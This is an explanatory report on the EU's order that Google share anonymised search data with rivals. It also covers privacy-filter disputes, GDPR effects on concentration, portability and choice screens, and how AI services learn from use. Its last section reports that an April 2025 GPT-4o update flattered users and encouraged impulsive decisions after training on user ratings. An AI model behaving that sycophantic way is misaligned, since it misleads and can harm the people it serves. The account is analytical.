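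Many smaller search engines and chatbots avoid some of this work by sending their users' queries to a larger company and showing its results, an arrangement called syndication. In August 2025 Microsoft closed the service through which developers bought Bing's results, and the replacement costs 40 to 483% more. The Commission hopes that Google's data will help such companies rely more on their own search technology.

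### An offer that almost nobody took

Google opened its first licensing programme the day before the law began to apply. For each query, the dataset gave the country, the type of device, the results, their average position, and how often people saw and clicked them. Google released the data once a quarter, and it was on average four and a half months old when a buyer received it. A full quarter's file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Even at the lowest price, a year of data would have cost a search company with nearly €50 million in revenue about 13% of that revenue.

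To protect privacy, Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. A second rule removed details about results that too few people had seen. The two rules removed 90 to 100% of unique queries and 30 to 40% of query volume, according to Google's figures, which the Commission published only as ranges. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), an American research centre, put the losses at more than 99% and 42%.

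Only one company signed a licence, and it bought just a sample. The data was incomplete, old and expensive, so it is hard to tell which problem deterred the others. The lack of buyers is therefore weak evidence about whether rivals would want a better dataset.

Other evidence suggests that they would. The Commission consulted more than 20 outside parties before opening formal proceedings and reports significant interest from rival search engines. When it asked market participants to rate types of data from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning essential, they gave 4.2 to data on how long users spend looking at results. But a company that hopes to get data cheaply has an incentive to call it essential. Its willingness to pay for the data and the necessary audits will be a better test of demand.

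### Why rare queries matter most to a small rival

Deleting nearly all the different queries can remove only a third of searches, because many people type the same few things. Suppose 100 people each do one search. Sixty-five type "weather", and the other 35 each type something nobody else does. Under its rule, Google would release the 65 searches for "weather" and delete the other 35, which make up 35% of the searches but 97% of the different queries (35 of 36).

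A small search engine already has plenty of clicks on "weather" from its own users. It may never have received the other 35 queries, which are the kind on which Cliqz fell behind Google. Google's first dataset would therefore have mostly duplicated the small engine's own data. The real figures are even more lopsided than the example. Over 13 months, 80 to 90% of the different queries that Google receives worldwide each come from only one user.

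Google's rule treated any rare query as a privacy risk to the person who typed it. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* gives the example of a query asking whether Kellogg's or General Mills products contain GMO ingredients. Perhaps nobody else has used those exact words, but millions of people could have, so the query doesn't reveal who typed it.

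The Commission's rule applies to the parts of a query instead. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, then splits the remaining text into words. A query passes if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have searched for each part. The rule removes only 10 to 20% of unique queries.

Unlike Google's rule, the Commission's rule keeps rare combinations of common words, though it still removes rare words. Suppose 1,000 people search for the cartridge for a discontinued tap using 200 different wordings, none typed by more than 29 people. Google's rule deletes all 1,000 searches. Under the Commission's rule, "cartridge", "tap" and the maker's name are common enough to pass, so a rival can see most of the searches. The Commission's rule still deletes a query with a part number that only 40 people have typed.

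In May 2026 Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission objected that this would change what people had asked. For example, "Bus from dundrum to red cow", a query about travel within Dublin, would become "dundrum to red cow". Google's software scored the two as 97% similar. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries over 13 months would have kept their original wording.

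### From Google's log to a rival's copy

In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, the privacy engineer Desfontaines describes one of his own searches. He typed "grand prix", looked at the results for less than two seconds, and changed the query to "grand prix attack", a chess opening. He left the first page he clicked after 1.5 seconds and the second, on Reddit, after 37.8 seconds. Then he clicked on a video and didn't return.

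A rival would receive a less detailed version of this record. Google must remove his account name, internet address and the exact time, but keep the day. It replaces his location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people, and each exact duration with one of five ranges. The rival would still see which results he was shown, where they appeared on the page, and in what order he clicked them.

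Google must normally separate each person's searches so that nobody can combine them into a profile. It may keep up to three together if the user clicked on a suggested query or typed a new one that contains the old one. For example, a search for "grand prix" could stay linked to a later search for "grand prix attack". If the user had typed "chess openings" as the second search, a rival receiving the data wouldn't know that the same person had made both.

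Each record must also come from a group of at least 1,000 signed-in users who searched on the same day and share a region, language and type of device. For example, fewer than 1,000 signed-in Danish speakers may search on tablets in a rural region of Portugal on a given day. Google would then give their location only as Portugal, and would delete the records if the group were still too small. The Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Desfontaines gives 25,000.

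| | Google's first offer | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries removed | 90–100% | 10–20% for rare terms, plus the longest queries |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual records, released daily |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region, or country for small groups |
| What users did | Clicks | Also order and length of clicks, viewing, hovering and scrolling |
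| Chatbots with search | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years for each recipient |
| Price | €1.6–9.9 million a quarter | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |

Google also objected to sharing data about paid results, arguing that it would reveal its advertisers' business. But a rival that ignores advertisements can misread the clicks. In an example from the decision, 70% of people who search for "odm" click on a sponsored hockey result, 10% on an ordinary hockey link and 20% on a link about manufacturers. Without the advertisement, manufacturing looks like the more common meaning. The Commission decided that Google must show that there was an advertisement and how people used it, but must remove its web address. Desfontaines, however, writes that the final measures exclude sponsored results altogether.

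### Who may use it, and for what

An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if the company is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. These rules keep out people who might set up a fake search engine to get the data, but they also exclude real start-ups with little money.

An independent auditor must check each recipient's safeguards before Google shares any data with it, again within six months, and then every year. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records, delete it after 13 months, and not try to identify anyone. They may use it to improve search, but not for advertising or to copy Google's results systematically.

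The data must be at least seven days old, partly because Google needs time to process and anonymise it. That delay makes no difference for searches about a tap cartridge, but data on breaking news would arrive only after many people had stopped searching for it. Sharing will therefore help less with searches about recent events, one of the areas where the American court found Google's lead to be greatest.

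Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, a limit that the Commission intends, like the delay, to encourage companies to develop their own technology. Google must share data for as long as its search engine remains designated under the Act, so new rivals can begin their own five-year periods later. The American order, by contrast, ends for everybody after six years.

### Why chatbots count as search engines

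Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. It said that people use them for different purposes and that chatbots can't handle queries where someone types a site's name just to get there. The Commission answered that EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, whatever form the query or the results take. Chatbots can also supply a link to a named site.

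This is a sensible reading of what chatbots do when they look something up. To find current pages for grounding an answer, a chatbot's search component has to copy pages, interpret queries and rank results, as an ordinary search engine does. If Google's records show that people with a certain old tap keep choosing one supplier's page, the chatbot can learn to retrieve that page too.

In April 2026 Google sent the Commission a paper arguing that Article 6(11) did not require it to support grounding for generative AI. The Commission rejected this argument but limited how chatbot companies can use the data. They may use it to train the software that finds and ranks pages, but not the general-purpose language model that writes the answer. They must also test any model they train on the data to make sure it doesn't repeat records in a way that could identify someone.

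Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, had warned that including chatbots would affect how companies reused the data and how somebody might identify a user. The ban on general training limits that reuse. The audits matter because compliance may be hard to check from outside.

The privacy filters also make the data less useful for chatbots than for ordinary search engines. They remove the longest 5% of unique queries in each language. In English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters, which excludes the kind of question people tend to ask chatbots, such as "Which cartridge fits the kitchen tap that was already in my flat when I bought it in 1998?" For AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search, Google has to share only the first query of each session.

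The Commission also held that Gemini gives people access to Google Search, but it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Companies with rival chatbots will therefore get data on how people use Google's results pages before they get any from Gemini, even though the Commission was concerned that Google's advantage would extend to chatbots.

### Can anyone identify the person who searched?

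Google's main objection was privacy. According to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii wrote to the Commission that a team had identified people in under two hours from data processed under the draft rules of April 2026. Google has an obvious interest in keeping the data, but others shared the concern. TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative* (2026) reports that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik and the rival search engine Brave also criticised the draft. Brave's criticism deserves particular weight because a smaller search engine stands to gain from the sharing.

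The Commission then tightened the rules. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, notes that the minimum group size rose from 50 users to 1,000. The Commission also removed exact times and screen measurements, which can help identify a user, and limited linked searches to three.

The Commission didn't accept that Google had broken the method. By its account, Google used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, and tested for at least two months in all. They worked without the contracts and security controls that would restrict a real recipient, and they chose the queries most likely to identify someone. The Commission asked whether an attacker could find a chosen person's searches, identify the author of a random search, or identify many people by simple means, and concluded that Google had shown none of these. Google's examples are good evidence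 that some people were at risk under the draft, but not that a recipient could routinely identify users.

Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the method, accepts that the filters leave some risk and relies on the contracts and audits to reduce it further. The greatest danger is that someone could link many searches by the same person. In 2006 AOL released search logs that replaced each user's name with a number, and journalists identified some users by reading all the searches under one number.

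The Commission's experts tested whether software could put separated searches back together. In a group of 1,000 queries, it was right as little as 10% of the time for queries on similar topics, and little better than guessing for unrelated ones. For very similar queries, it was right about 50% of the time in groups of 5,000. The report had mistakenly put this figure at 20%, an error Google noticed. Unrelated searches reveal more when combined, so the low success rate for them matters most. Google also complained that the tests concentrated on English and on searches made on the same day.

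A query made entirely of common words can still point to one person. Each word in "divorce lawyer head teacher Dingle" is common enough to pass, but a reader might guess which head teacher in the small Irish town it concerned. The head teacher could have typed it, or a neighbour could have. The Commission interprets Article 6(11) as requiring Google to anonymise only the person who searched. EU data protection law still protects people who appear in the queries, and recipients must comply with it.

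Google says the law requires complete anonymisation before any data leaves the company, and that contracts therefore can't make up for weak filters. The Commission replies that the Act also bars gatekeepers from substantially reducing the data's usefulness. Talus accepted that contracts could reduce a small remaining risk in this case, but wrote that the board's comments were not a general endorsement. The EU courts will probably have to decide who is right.

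The public consultation helps little in judging the dispute. It drew more than 140 contributions, but Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties with its criticisms, and at least 30 of them responded or approached the Commission. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. Search engines that hoped to receive the data also had an interest in the outcome.

### What the data should cost

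Google wanted a price based on what the data is worth to the buyer, as in patent licensing, and called a price based on cost a form of expropriation. It compared the data with products such as syndicated search results and panel surveys. Its calculations produced totals as high as $20–25 billion, depending on the method. The Commission found the comparisons unsuitable. For example, very few companies sell syndicated results, so the price of those results probably includes a premium caused by weak competition.

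Under the decision, Google can charge the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the money it invests to do this. Each recipient pays the costs specific to it and an equal share of the common ones. Suppose the system costs €12 million to build. If three companies have qualified or begun an audit when Google sets the price, each pays €4 million towards it. If twelve have, each pays €1 million. The price therefore depends on demand but not on the value of the data.

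Google can charge more if it proves that its own use of the data doesn't cover the cost of collecting it. The Commission thus assumes, as Prüfer and Schottmüller do, that clicks are a by-product of running a search engine, but lets Google show otherwise. A very large recipient, such as a company worth at least €75 billion, may have to pay an additional margin.

Wolters Kluwer's commentary points out that a patent owner who wants licence fees is tempted to overcharge, whereas Google will earn almost nothing from its low-priced licences and will help its competitors. Google therefore has more reason to delay or to supply poor data. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes DuckDuckGo's Aurélien Mähl, who complains that recipients face strict audits while nobody outside Google has to audit the costs and filters it reports.

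DuckDuckGo's complaint is reasonable, even though the company wants cheap and detailed data. The Commission may audit Google's costs, and Google has to tell recipients every quarter how much data each filter removed. But even the Commission had trouble getting information from Google. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish search data. Google gave it access in July, then sent a new version in September after the Commission found inconsistencies. Pasquale's proposals for auditing secretive companies would face the same difficulty.

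### Before the first data arrives

Google had until the end of August 2026 to publish a page for applicants and submit an application form for review. Search Engine Journal's *Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* dates the updated page, which includes a form, to 31 August, so Google appears to have met at least the public part of this deadline. On that page, Google announced plans for licence agreements from 17 September and data samples from 16 November, but this doesn't establish that it kept to those dates. The Commission's timetable also required cost estimates by September and the finished dataset by November. The final price is due in January 2027, when sharing has to begin.

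The first recipients may have to wait a little longer. Once a company has passed its audit, signed a licence and accepted the price, Google has ten days to give it access. Setting the price could also be delayed if Google proposes an unsuitable way of calculating it.

Google has asked the EU's General Court to overturn the decision, Schwartz (2026) reported on 29 September in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the EU would force the company "to share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The Commission's rules exclude search histories and allow only separate queries and short chains of up to three queries. His point about anonymisation is more serious, and the court may have to rule on it.

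The inquiry has shown that the choice of privacy filter can largely determine whether a dataset is useful or nearly worthless. The effect on competition is not yet known, because no rival has had time to use the new data. The benefits may also be uneven. Rijo expects Bing and DuckDuckGo to be able to use the data immediately, while the European search engines Ecosia and Qwant would first have to build the necessary systems. Yet Bing gained almost no users from Google's data in the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, and smaller companies have more to learn about rare queries.

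The Commission must evaluate the measures by July 2028, and it could use its own filter to do so. If the data helps, rivals' results should improve more for queries whose rarest word just passes the filter's 50-user limit than for similar queries that just miss it.

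## What happens when law limits or opens data

The EU's order to share search data is too new to have changed any market, but an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides some evidence. Since 25 May 2018, it has restricted how firms collect, share and use personal data, with fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. The law was meant to protect privacy, but researchers could also study its effect on competition, because anyone with the right software can record which other companies a website deals with.

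When someone opens a news site, her browser usually also contacts a dozen or so outside suppliers, which provide advertisements, count visitors, host videos or add a Facebook button. Many use a cookie, a small file that identifies her browser. A supplier that works with more sites can therefore learn about more people.

### Fewer suppliers and a larger share for Google

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded these contacts on more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018. They connected through France so that the sites would treat them as EU visitors. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Sites made three quarters of these cuts within a few days of the deadline, and cut advertising suppliers most, by 24%.

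Sites that dropped suppliers mostly kept the largest ones. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. The market shrank, and the proportion of sites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, but Google's share of all links between sites and suppliers rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. Two equal firms give 5,000 (50² + 50²), and ten equal firms give 1,000. In this market the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both figures are low because each site uses many suppliers and the index counts Google's products separately. Concentration rose 19% among suppliers that probably handle personal data and 6% among the rest, so sites were doing more than tidying up their pages. Without Google and Facebook,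 concentration would have fallen by 6%.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it and also found that Google gained, but by much less. Its overall share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in visitor statistics and 0.4 in advertising, and lost 1.1 in video and audio players. Part of the difference is probably because the data came from servers in California and shows how sites treated an American visitor, whom the GDPR often doesn't protect. Even sites outside the EU with no European audience used fewer suppliers, at least for a while.

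By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, and the average site had as many suppliers as before. Of the four largest kinds of supplier, only advertising remained more concentrated, by about 6%. The law may still have had an effect, because the number of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year and sites might have used more of them by then without the GDPR. Peukert and colleagues also found that third-party cookies stayed below their earlier level.

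Weak enforcement probably explains some of the recovery. Regulators issued no major fines to websites or their suppliers over these practices until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million. App developers may have ignored the law from the start. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that apps in Google's British app store contained about as many trackers after the law as before it, and that Google and Facebook still dominated tracking.

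Neither study of websites had a good control group, because the GDPR affects so many sites around the world. Peukert and colleagues also checked piracy sites, which have little reason to obey a privacy law. These sites did not significantly change their suppliers, so a general change in web technology is a less likely explanation.

The law may also have affected how many people visited websites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that the law's effect varied widely and that small sites were more vulnerable, although the harm did not shrink steadily as sites got bigger. A small site that loses visitors also loses data it could have learned from.

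These studies count links and visits. They show a change in the supply of data for advertising, which matters more for the revenue loop than for the quality of search results. They don't measure whether Google's predictions improved relative to its competitors', and every company's predictions may have got worse.

### Why a privacy rule can favour a firm that already has the data

Ten years before the GDPR took effect, the legal scholar Randal Picker predicted a problem of this kind in *Competition and Privacy in Web 2.0 and the Cloud* (2008). He discussed an American law that stops cable television companies from passing on customers' personal information to other companies. If one company buys another, it can use that company's customer information without anyone disclosing it to an outsider, so a limit on sharing between firms gives them a reason to merge.

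A firm that already offers many services doesn't need to merge. Picker points out that Google can use what it knows about people to choose advertisements without showing that information to the advertiser. A small advertising company that must buy its data from others can't avoid disclosure this way. Picker also expected the data feedback loop in search to become a barrier to entry, because only the search engine sees which results people reject. He had done some consulting on related issues, though he doesn't say for whom.

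The GDPR raises the cost of sharing in a similar way. If a website passes personal data to a supplier, it must tell its visitors, and it may be held partly responsible if the supplier breaks the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper earns €50,000 a year through Google and €500 through each of nine small advertising companies. If checking each supplier's compliance costs €1,000 a year, the newspaper will keep Google and drop the other nine, even if all ten treat personal data equally well.

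Another possible explanation is that people agree more readily to share data with a company they know. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used a known tool for requesting consent or giving notice with sites that didn't. Concentration rose by 25 points on the index in both groups, so requests for consent can't explain much of the increase, most of which came from the websites' own choices.

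Fear of legal trouble isn't the whole explanation either. In 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on people's consent, so they were harder to work with than many smaller suppliers. Sites kept them anyway, which suggests they were also worth more to the sites. Picker's claim about mergers needs separate evidence, because these studies only show which suppliers sites chose.

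### Stopping one firm from combining its own data

A rule that also applies inside a firm would remove the advantage Picker described. Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, tried to impose such a rule on Facebook in February 2019. It ordered the company not to add data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites to users' Facebook accounts unless the users freely agreed. Facebook had made accepting this a condition of using the service. The authority argued that people could hardly refuse when the dominant social network demanded it, so the condition was an abuse of market power as well as a privacy problem.

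Facebook fought the order for years, but in 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that a competition authority may consider data protection law when it decides whether a firm has abused its dominant position. The German authority closed the case in October 2024, after the company had given users more control over how it combined their data.

Article 5(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to combine a person's data across its main services, or with data from elsewhere, unless that person consents. If the person refuses, the gatekeeper can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between accepting the combination and paying for a version without advertisements.

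This rule addresses the domino effect in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, where a firm uses data from one market to win the next. Google can't use a person's searches to personalise an unrelated service without that person's consent. But it can still learn from all the searches within its search engine, where the loop that worries Pasquale operates. The rule also doesn't cover truly anonymous statistics. If Google knows that many people search for plumbers in a certain town, it can use that fact in a new product.

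Another weakness of Article 5(2) is its reliance on consent. If most people click "accept" to reach the page they want, a gatekeeper may keep most of its combined data, while a newcomer has none to combine. The rule's effect on competition therefore depends on how many people refuse and how much worse the gatekeeper's services become without their data.

### Letting people take their data with them

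Data portability is a person's ability to move her data from one service to another. The GDPR gives people a right to the data they have provided, in a form that another service can read. The Digital Markets Act goes further and requires gatekeepers to provide continuous access.

Picker gives an early example from the auction site eBay. Sellers there built up ratings from past buyers, but if they moved to another site, they lost those ratings and looked like beginners. ReverseAuction, a competitor, signed up as an eBay user, collected members' names, email addresses and ratings, and emailed the members to say they could reserve the same names on its own site. The FTC sued ReverseAuction over this in 2000. Picker accepts that the conduct was troubling but sees some virtue in it, because eBay's control of the ratings blocked competition.

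He also described thinking about leaving Google Reader, a program for following news sites. He could export his list of sites in a standard format, but he saw no easy way to take the labels he had put on thousands of stories, which he valued more. A right to portability is most useful if it covers data like these labels, which takes longest to replace.

Even complete data portability transfers only one person's records at a time. Those records can help a new service with within-user learning, because it doesn't have to start from nothing with that customer. They do little for across-user learning until a great many people move their data, and those people may differ from those who stay. For example, someone who brings ten years of searches to a new search engine may never have looked for a discontinued tap cartridge, so their records may not help it answer that query for others.

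A user's data on a social network is partly about other people. Pasquale (2021), in *Understanding Privacy Threats*, writes that portability would make it easier to switch networks but could expose a user's contacts on a network they never chose. Letting users take their friends' names and details, rather than only their own pictures, would make the new network more useful to them but riskier for their friends.

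There seems to be no before-and-after study of whether portability rights have made people switch platforms. A useful study would need to separate people who can download a file from the much smaller group who can move to a rival and carry on where they left off, because a download that no rival can use does not help competition.

### Asking people to choose

A choice screen is meant to influence which service people use, rather than who has access to data. It asks people to choose from several search engines or browsers instead of giving them a default. The Digital Markets Act has required gatekeepers to offer such screens since March 2024.

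A University of Antwerp study published in 2026 found that users moved to the browser Firefox, while Google kept about 90% of search. Google pays Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to be the browser's default search engine, so people can leave Google's browser and still search with Google. Having more users may give Mozilla some bargaining power with search engines that want to be the default, but Google can usually afford the highest bid, as the American trial showed.

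Google's stable share is also consistent with the simulation by Allcott and colleagues, in which a choice screen had a small effect. But total market share is an imprecise measure of a screen's effect because it includes people who chose a search engine years ago and have not seen the screen since. The fairest comparison would follow similar people who did and did not see the screen.

If a choice screen works better for browsers than for search engines, one reason may be that people find browsers easier to compare, or care less about changing them. Another may be that a Google user gives up little by choosing Firefox if she keeps the same search results. Both explanations could hold even if Google's search data didn't improve its results, so we can't tell from the Antwerp findings how strong the data feedback loop is.

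### Access to phones and messages for rival AI assistants

The European Commission's second decision of July 2026 specifies how Google must open Android features to AI assistants that compete with its own, Gemini. The Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to let other companies work, free of charge, with the same operating system features that its own services use.

Such features can matter even when two assistants give equally good answers. For example, a woman who is cooking might ask her phone to send a message. If only Gemini can hear the request and open the messaging app, she can't use a rival assistant until she has washed her hands. She will get used to Gemini, and Google will receive a record of her request.

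A similar dispute concerns the tools that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms for these tools to bar companies whose main product was a general AI chatbot, starting on 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. The new terms still allowed a shop to use AI to answer its customers, but did not allow OpenAI to offer ChatGPT as a contact. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

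Both cases are about access to users. Opening Android or WhatsApp to rivals gives them none of the records that Google or Meta has collected. Rivals can start collecting their own, but only if people choose their assistants. By contrast, the order to share search data gives a search engine data to learn from before it has won more users, but does not give it access to users.

A new competitor may need both. If Google's lead comes mainly from defaults and habit, as the experiments on search users suggest it often does, access should help more. If a rival's answers are too poor to keep the people who try it, access will bring it users who don't stay. A regulator could find out which problem is greater by checking whether people who try a newly admitted assistant keep using it.

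### Does more competition protect privacy?

Many competition scholars treat privacy as one aspect of quality, so they expect competition to improve privacy just as it lowers prices. Douglas (2021), in *The New Antitrust/Data Privacy Law Interface*, calls this account incomplete, because privacy has become a separate body of law that can conflict with competition law.

Facebook's history gives the optimistic view some support. *Disciplining Mechanisms* (Ormerod, 2026) cites Dina Srinivasan's finding that while Facebook was competing with other social networks, it promised not to track people. Its tracking became hard to escape only after it was dominant.

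Television makers, by contrast, increased their tracking of viewers. According to Ormerod, Vizio and Roku sold sets at or below cost and made their profit by recording what people watched. Competitors such as LG and Samsung, which earned small margins on each set, saw how much money their rivals made from data and began tracking more themselves. Shoppers can easily compare prices but not what each set records, so competition improved prices while privacy got worse. Pasquale makes the same point about internet providers, which sold information about their customers' behaviour in search of new revenue.

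Ormerod gives three reasons why privacy rules can harm competition. A large firm can spread the cost of compliance software over more users, a newcomer loses data it needs to challenge the leader, and a firm with a lot of data can guess what the missing records would have contained. As an example of the third, he says that Apple's decision to make iPhone apps ask before tracking people helped Meta and Google and hurt smaller firms such as Snap and Pinterest. Meta could only have gained relative to its smaller rivals, since it told investors in 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year.

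Bamberger and Corren (2026), in *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, argue that most attempts to use competition law to protect privacy are mistaken. They define privacy as freedom from surveillance, a stricter test than whether somebody clicked "accept". By that test, making a dominant firm share its records may help its rivals, but it also lets more companies watch people. They identify two situations in which the aims of privacy and competition agree. In the first, a regulator stops merging companies from combining their data. The European Commission did this when Google bought the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit, and Google promised not to use Europeans' health data from the devices for advertising for ten years. In the second, a dominant firm uses its power to impose worse privacy on people who can't leave, which was the German authority's complaint against Facebook.

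Their warning applies to search data, but the conflict there is a matter of degree, because a stricter privacy filter protects people more but makes the data less useful to rivals. Ormerod accepts that sharing Google's index spreads data more widely, but thinks policymakers may reasonably find this worthwhile. Bamberger and Corren would regulate the collection, use and sale of personal data directly rather than rely on competition to protect privacy.

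Ormerod also prefers direct rules for most data practices, such as a ban on targeted advertising and a tax on some kinds of personalisation. But he thinks the largest firms are too big to regulate unless competition law makes them smaller. Facebook's record $5 billion privacy penalty in 2019 equalled about a month of its revenue. A break-up would also change how Picker's argument applies, because moving a person's data from an independent Instagram to Facebook would count as sharing between firms, which the ordinary privacy rules would make harder.

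Pasquale had already argued in 2013 that the law should restrict how firms use data instead of asking people to restrict its collection. He imagines one group with the time and money to manage its privacy and hire experts to present its members in the best light, and another that is too busy working several jobs to do so. A right to refuse collection helps the first group get ahead of the second, whereas a ban on a harmful use protects both. Refusing may also achieve little, because a firm can infer from someone's shopping that she is ill without seeing a medical record.

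Limiting how firms use data also has an advantage for competition. If the law forbids charging people more because they seem desperate, the ban applies whether the seller collected the evidence itself or bought it, so a large firm gains nothing by keeping everything in-house. The limit would reduce a platform's power over its users, but it would not give a rival search engine any click data, and Google could keep using its own to improve its results.

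Ormerod notes that Pasquale has since proposed licences for firms that use data and the AI built on it, so that the public can decide which uses are acceptable. The effect on competition would depend largely on how the authorities enforced the requirement. If a licence cost €1 million, Google could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to spend most of its first investment on it. Licensing could then become a new barrier to entry, unless small firms paid less or needed a licence only for the most dangerous uses.

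## Whether use makes AI services stronger

Use can strengthen an AI chatbot in four ways. The developer can train its next model on people's conversations, adjust the model to give more of the answers they like, remember what each person wants, and spend what they pay it on computing power. These effects should favour OpenAI, because more Americans rely on ChatGPT than on any other assistant. The evidence is much better for some of the effects than for others.

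### Conversations as training data

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next words in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, which can come from users' conversations. If someone asks ChatGPT about a dripping tap and later writes that the cartridge it suggested doesn't fit, OpenAI has evidence of a mistake and perhaps the information to correct it.

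A conversation is harder to learn from than a click, though, because someone who stops replying to a chatbot may have solved their problem or given up. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested Ground* that the complexity of conversations makes it hard to build a chatbot that improves itself as efficiently as a search engine. They add that a model trained on the output of earlier models may magnify those models' errors, and chatbots write much of the text in any conversation. Three of the four researchers have advised technology companies on AI and competition law, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI.

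Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, agree that AI models have a data feedback loop but write that user data is not the main source of improvement. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, takes the opposite view, that market power in AI comes less from owning a large stock of data than from controlling how new data is generated and who can use it. Radsch's case study is Google's search monopoly. The evidence about clicks is good there, but a chatbot may not learn from its users in the same way.

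A developer could settle much of this question by training two copies of a model, one with users' conversations and one without, and comparing their answers. No developer seems to have published such a test, so the claims that conversations protect the leading service and that they hardly matter both rest mostly on assertion.

The companies' terms suggest that conversations have some value. In April 2023 OpenAI began to let people turn off their ChatGPT history, and said it would not train on those chats and would delete them after 30 days. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its consumer terms so that it could train on people's chats unless they opted out. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, instead of 30 days. Like Yahoo's return to longer search logs, this shows that a company thinks old data might be valuable, but not whether the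 data improves its service.

Business customers usually get stricter terms on how their data is used. In his 2024 slides, Hagiu describes customised versions of ChatGPT that improve as a company's employees use them, while the company's data stays out of the general model. This produces within-user learning but no across-user learning, so a developer can have many business customers and still learn little from them that improves the service for others.

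Consumers could also withhold their data, but many don't know they have a choice. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Nearly all were concerned about privacy, but knowledge of the company's training policy, rather than level of concern, predicted whether they protected themselves. When they chose between hypothetical subscriptions, they put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. They put less value on keeping their conversations out of training.

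### Ratings and live behaviour

The clearest account of an AI product learning from use comes from the company behind Cursor, a programming tool. As a programmer types, Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change to the code, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or ignores it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on these decisions.

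They use reinforcement learning, which gives each action a score and adjusts the model towards actions that score well. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average score for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real scoring also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible later suggestions.

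The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. The new model would make 79, and they would accept about 38% of those, which is still 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers concentrate but isn't the same as writing better code.

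This method needs a constant supply of new data, because each round of training requires people's reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day and takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. A competitor with a hundredth of the traffic would need about a week to collect as much. It couldn't catch up by buying Cursor's old records, since they would show how people reacted to a different model. But it might not need as much data per round, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how well the method works with less.

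User ratings can also make a model worse, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. After an update that month, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the added signal probably weakened another that had limited flattery. The update included other changes, so the ratings may explain only part of the problem.

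OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the good results with users. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, four days after the release started.

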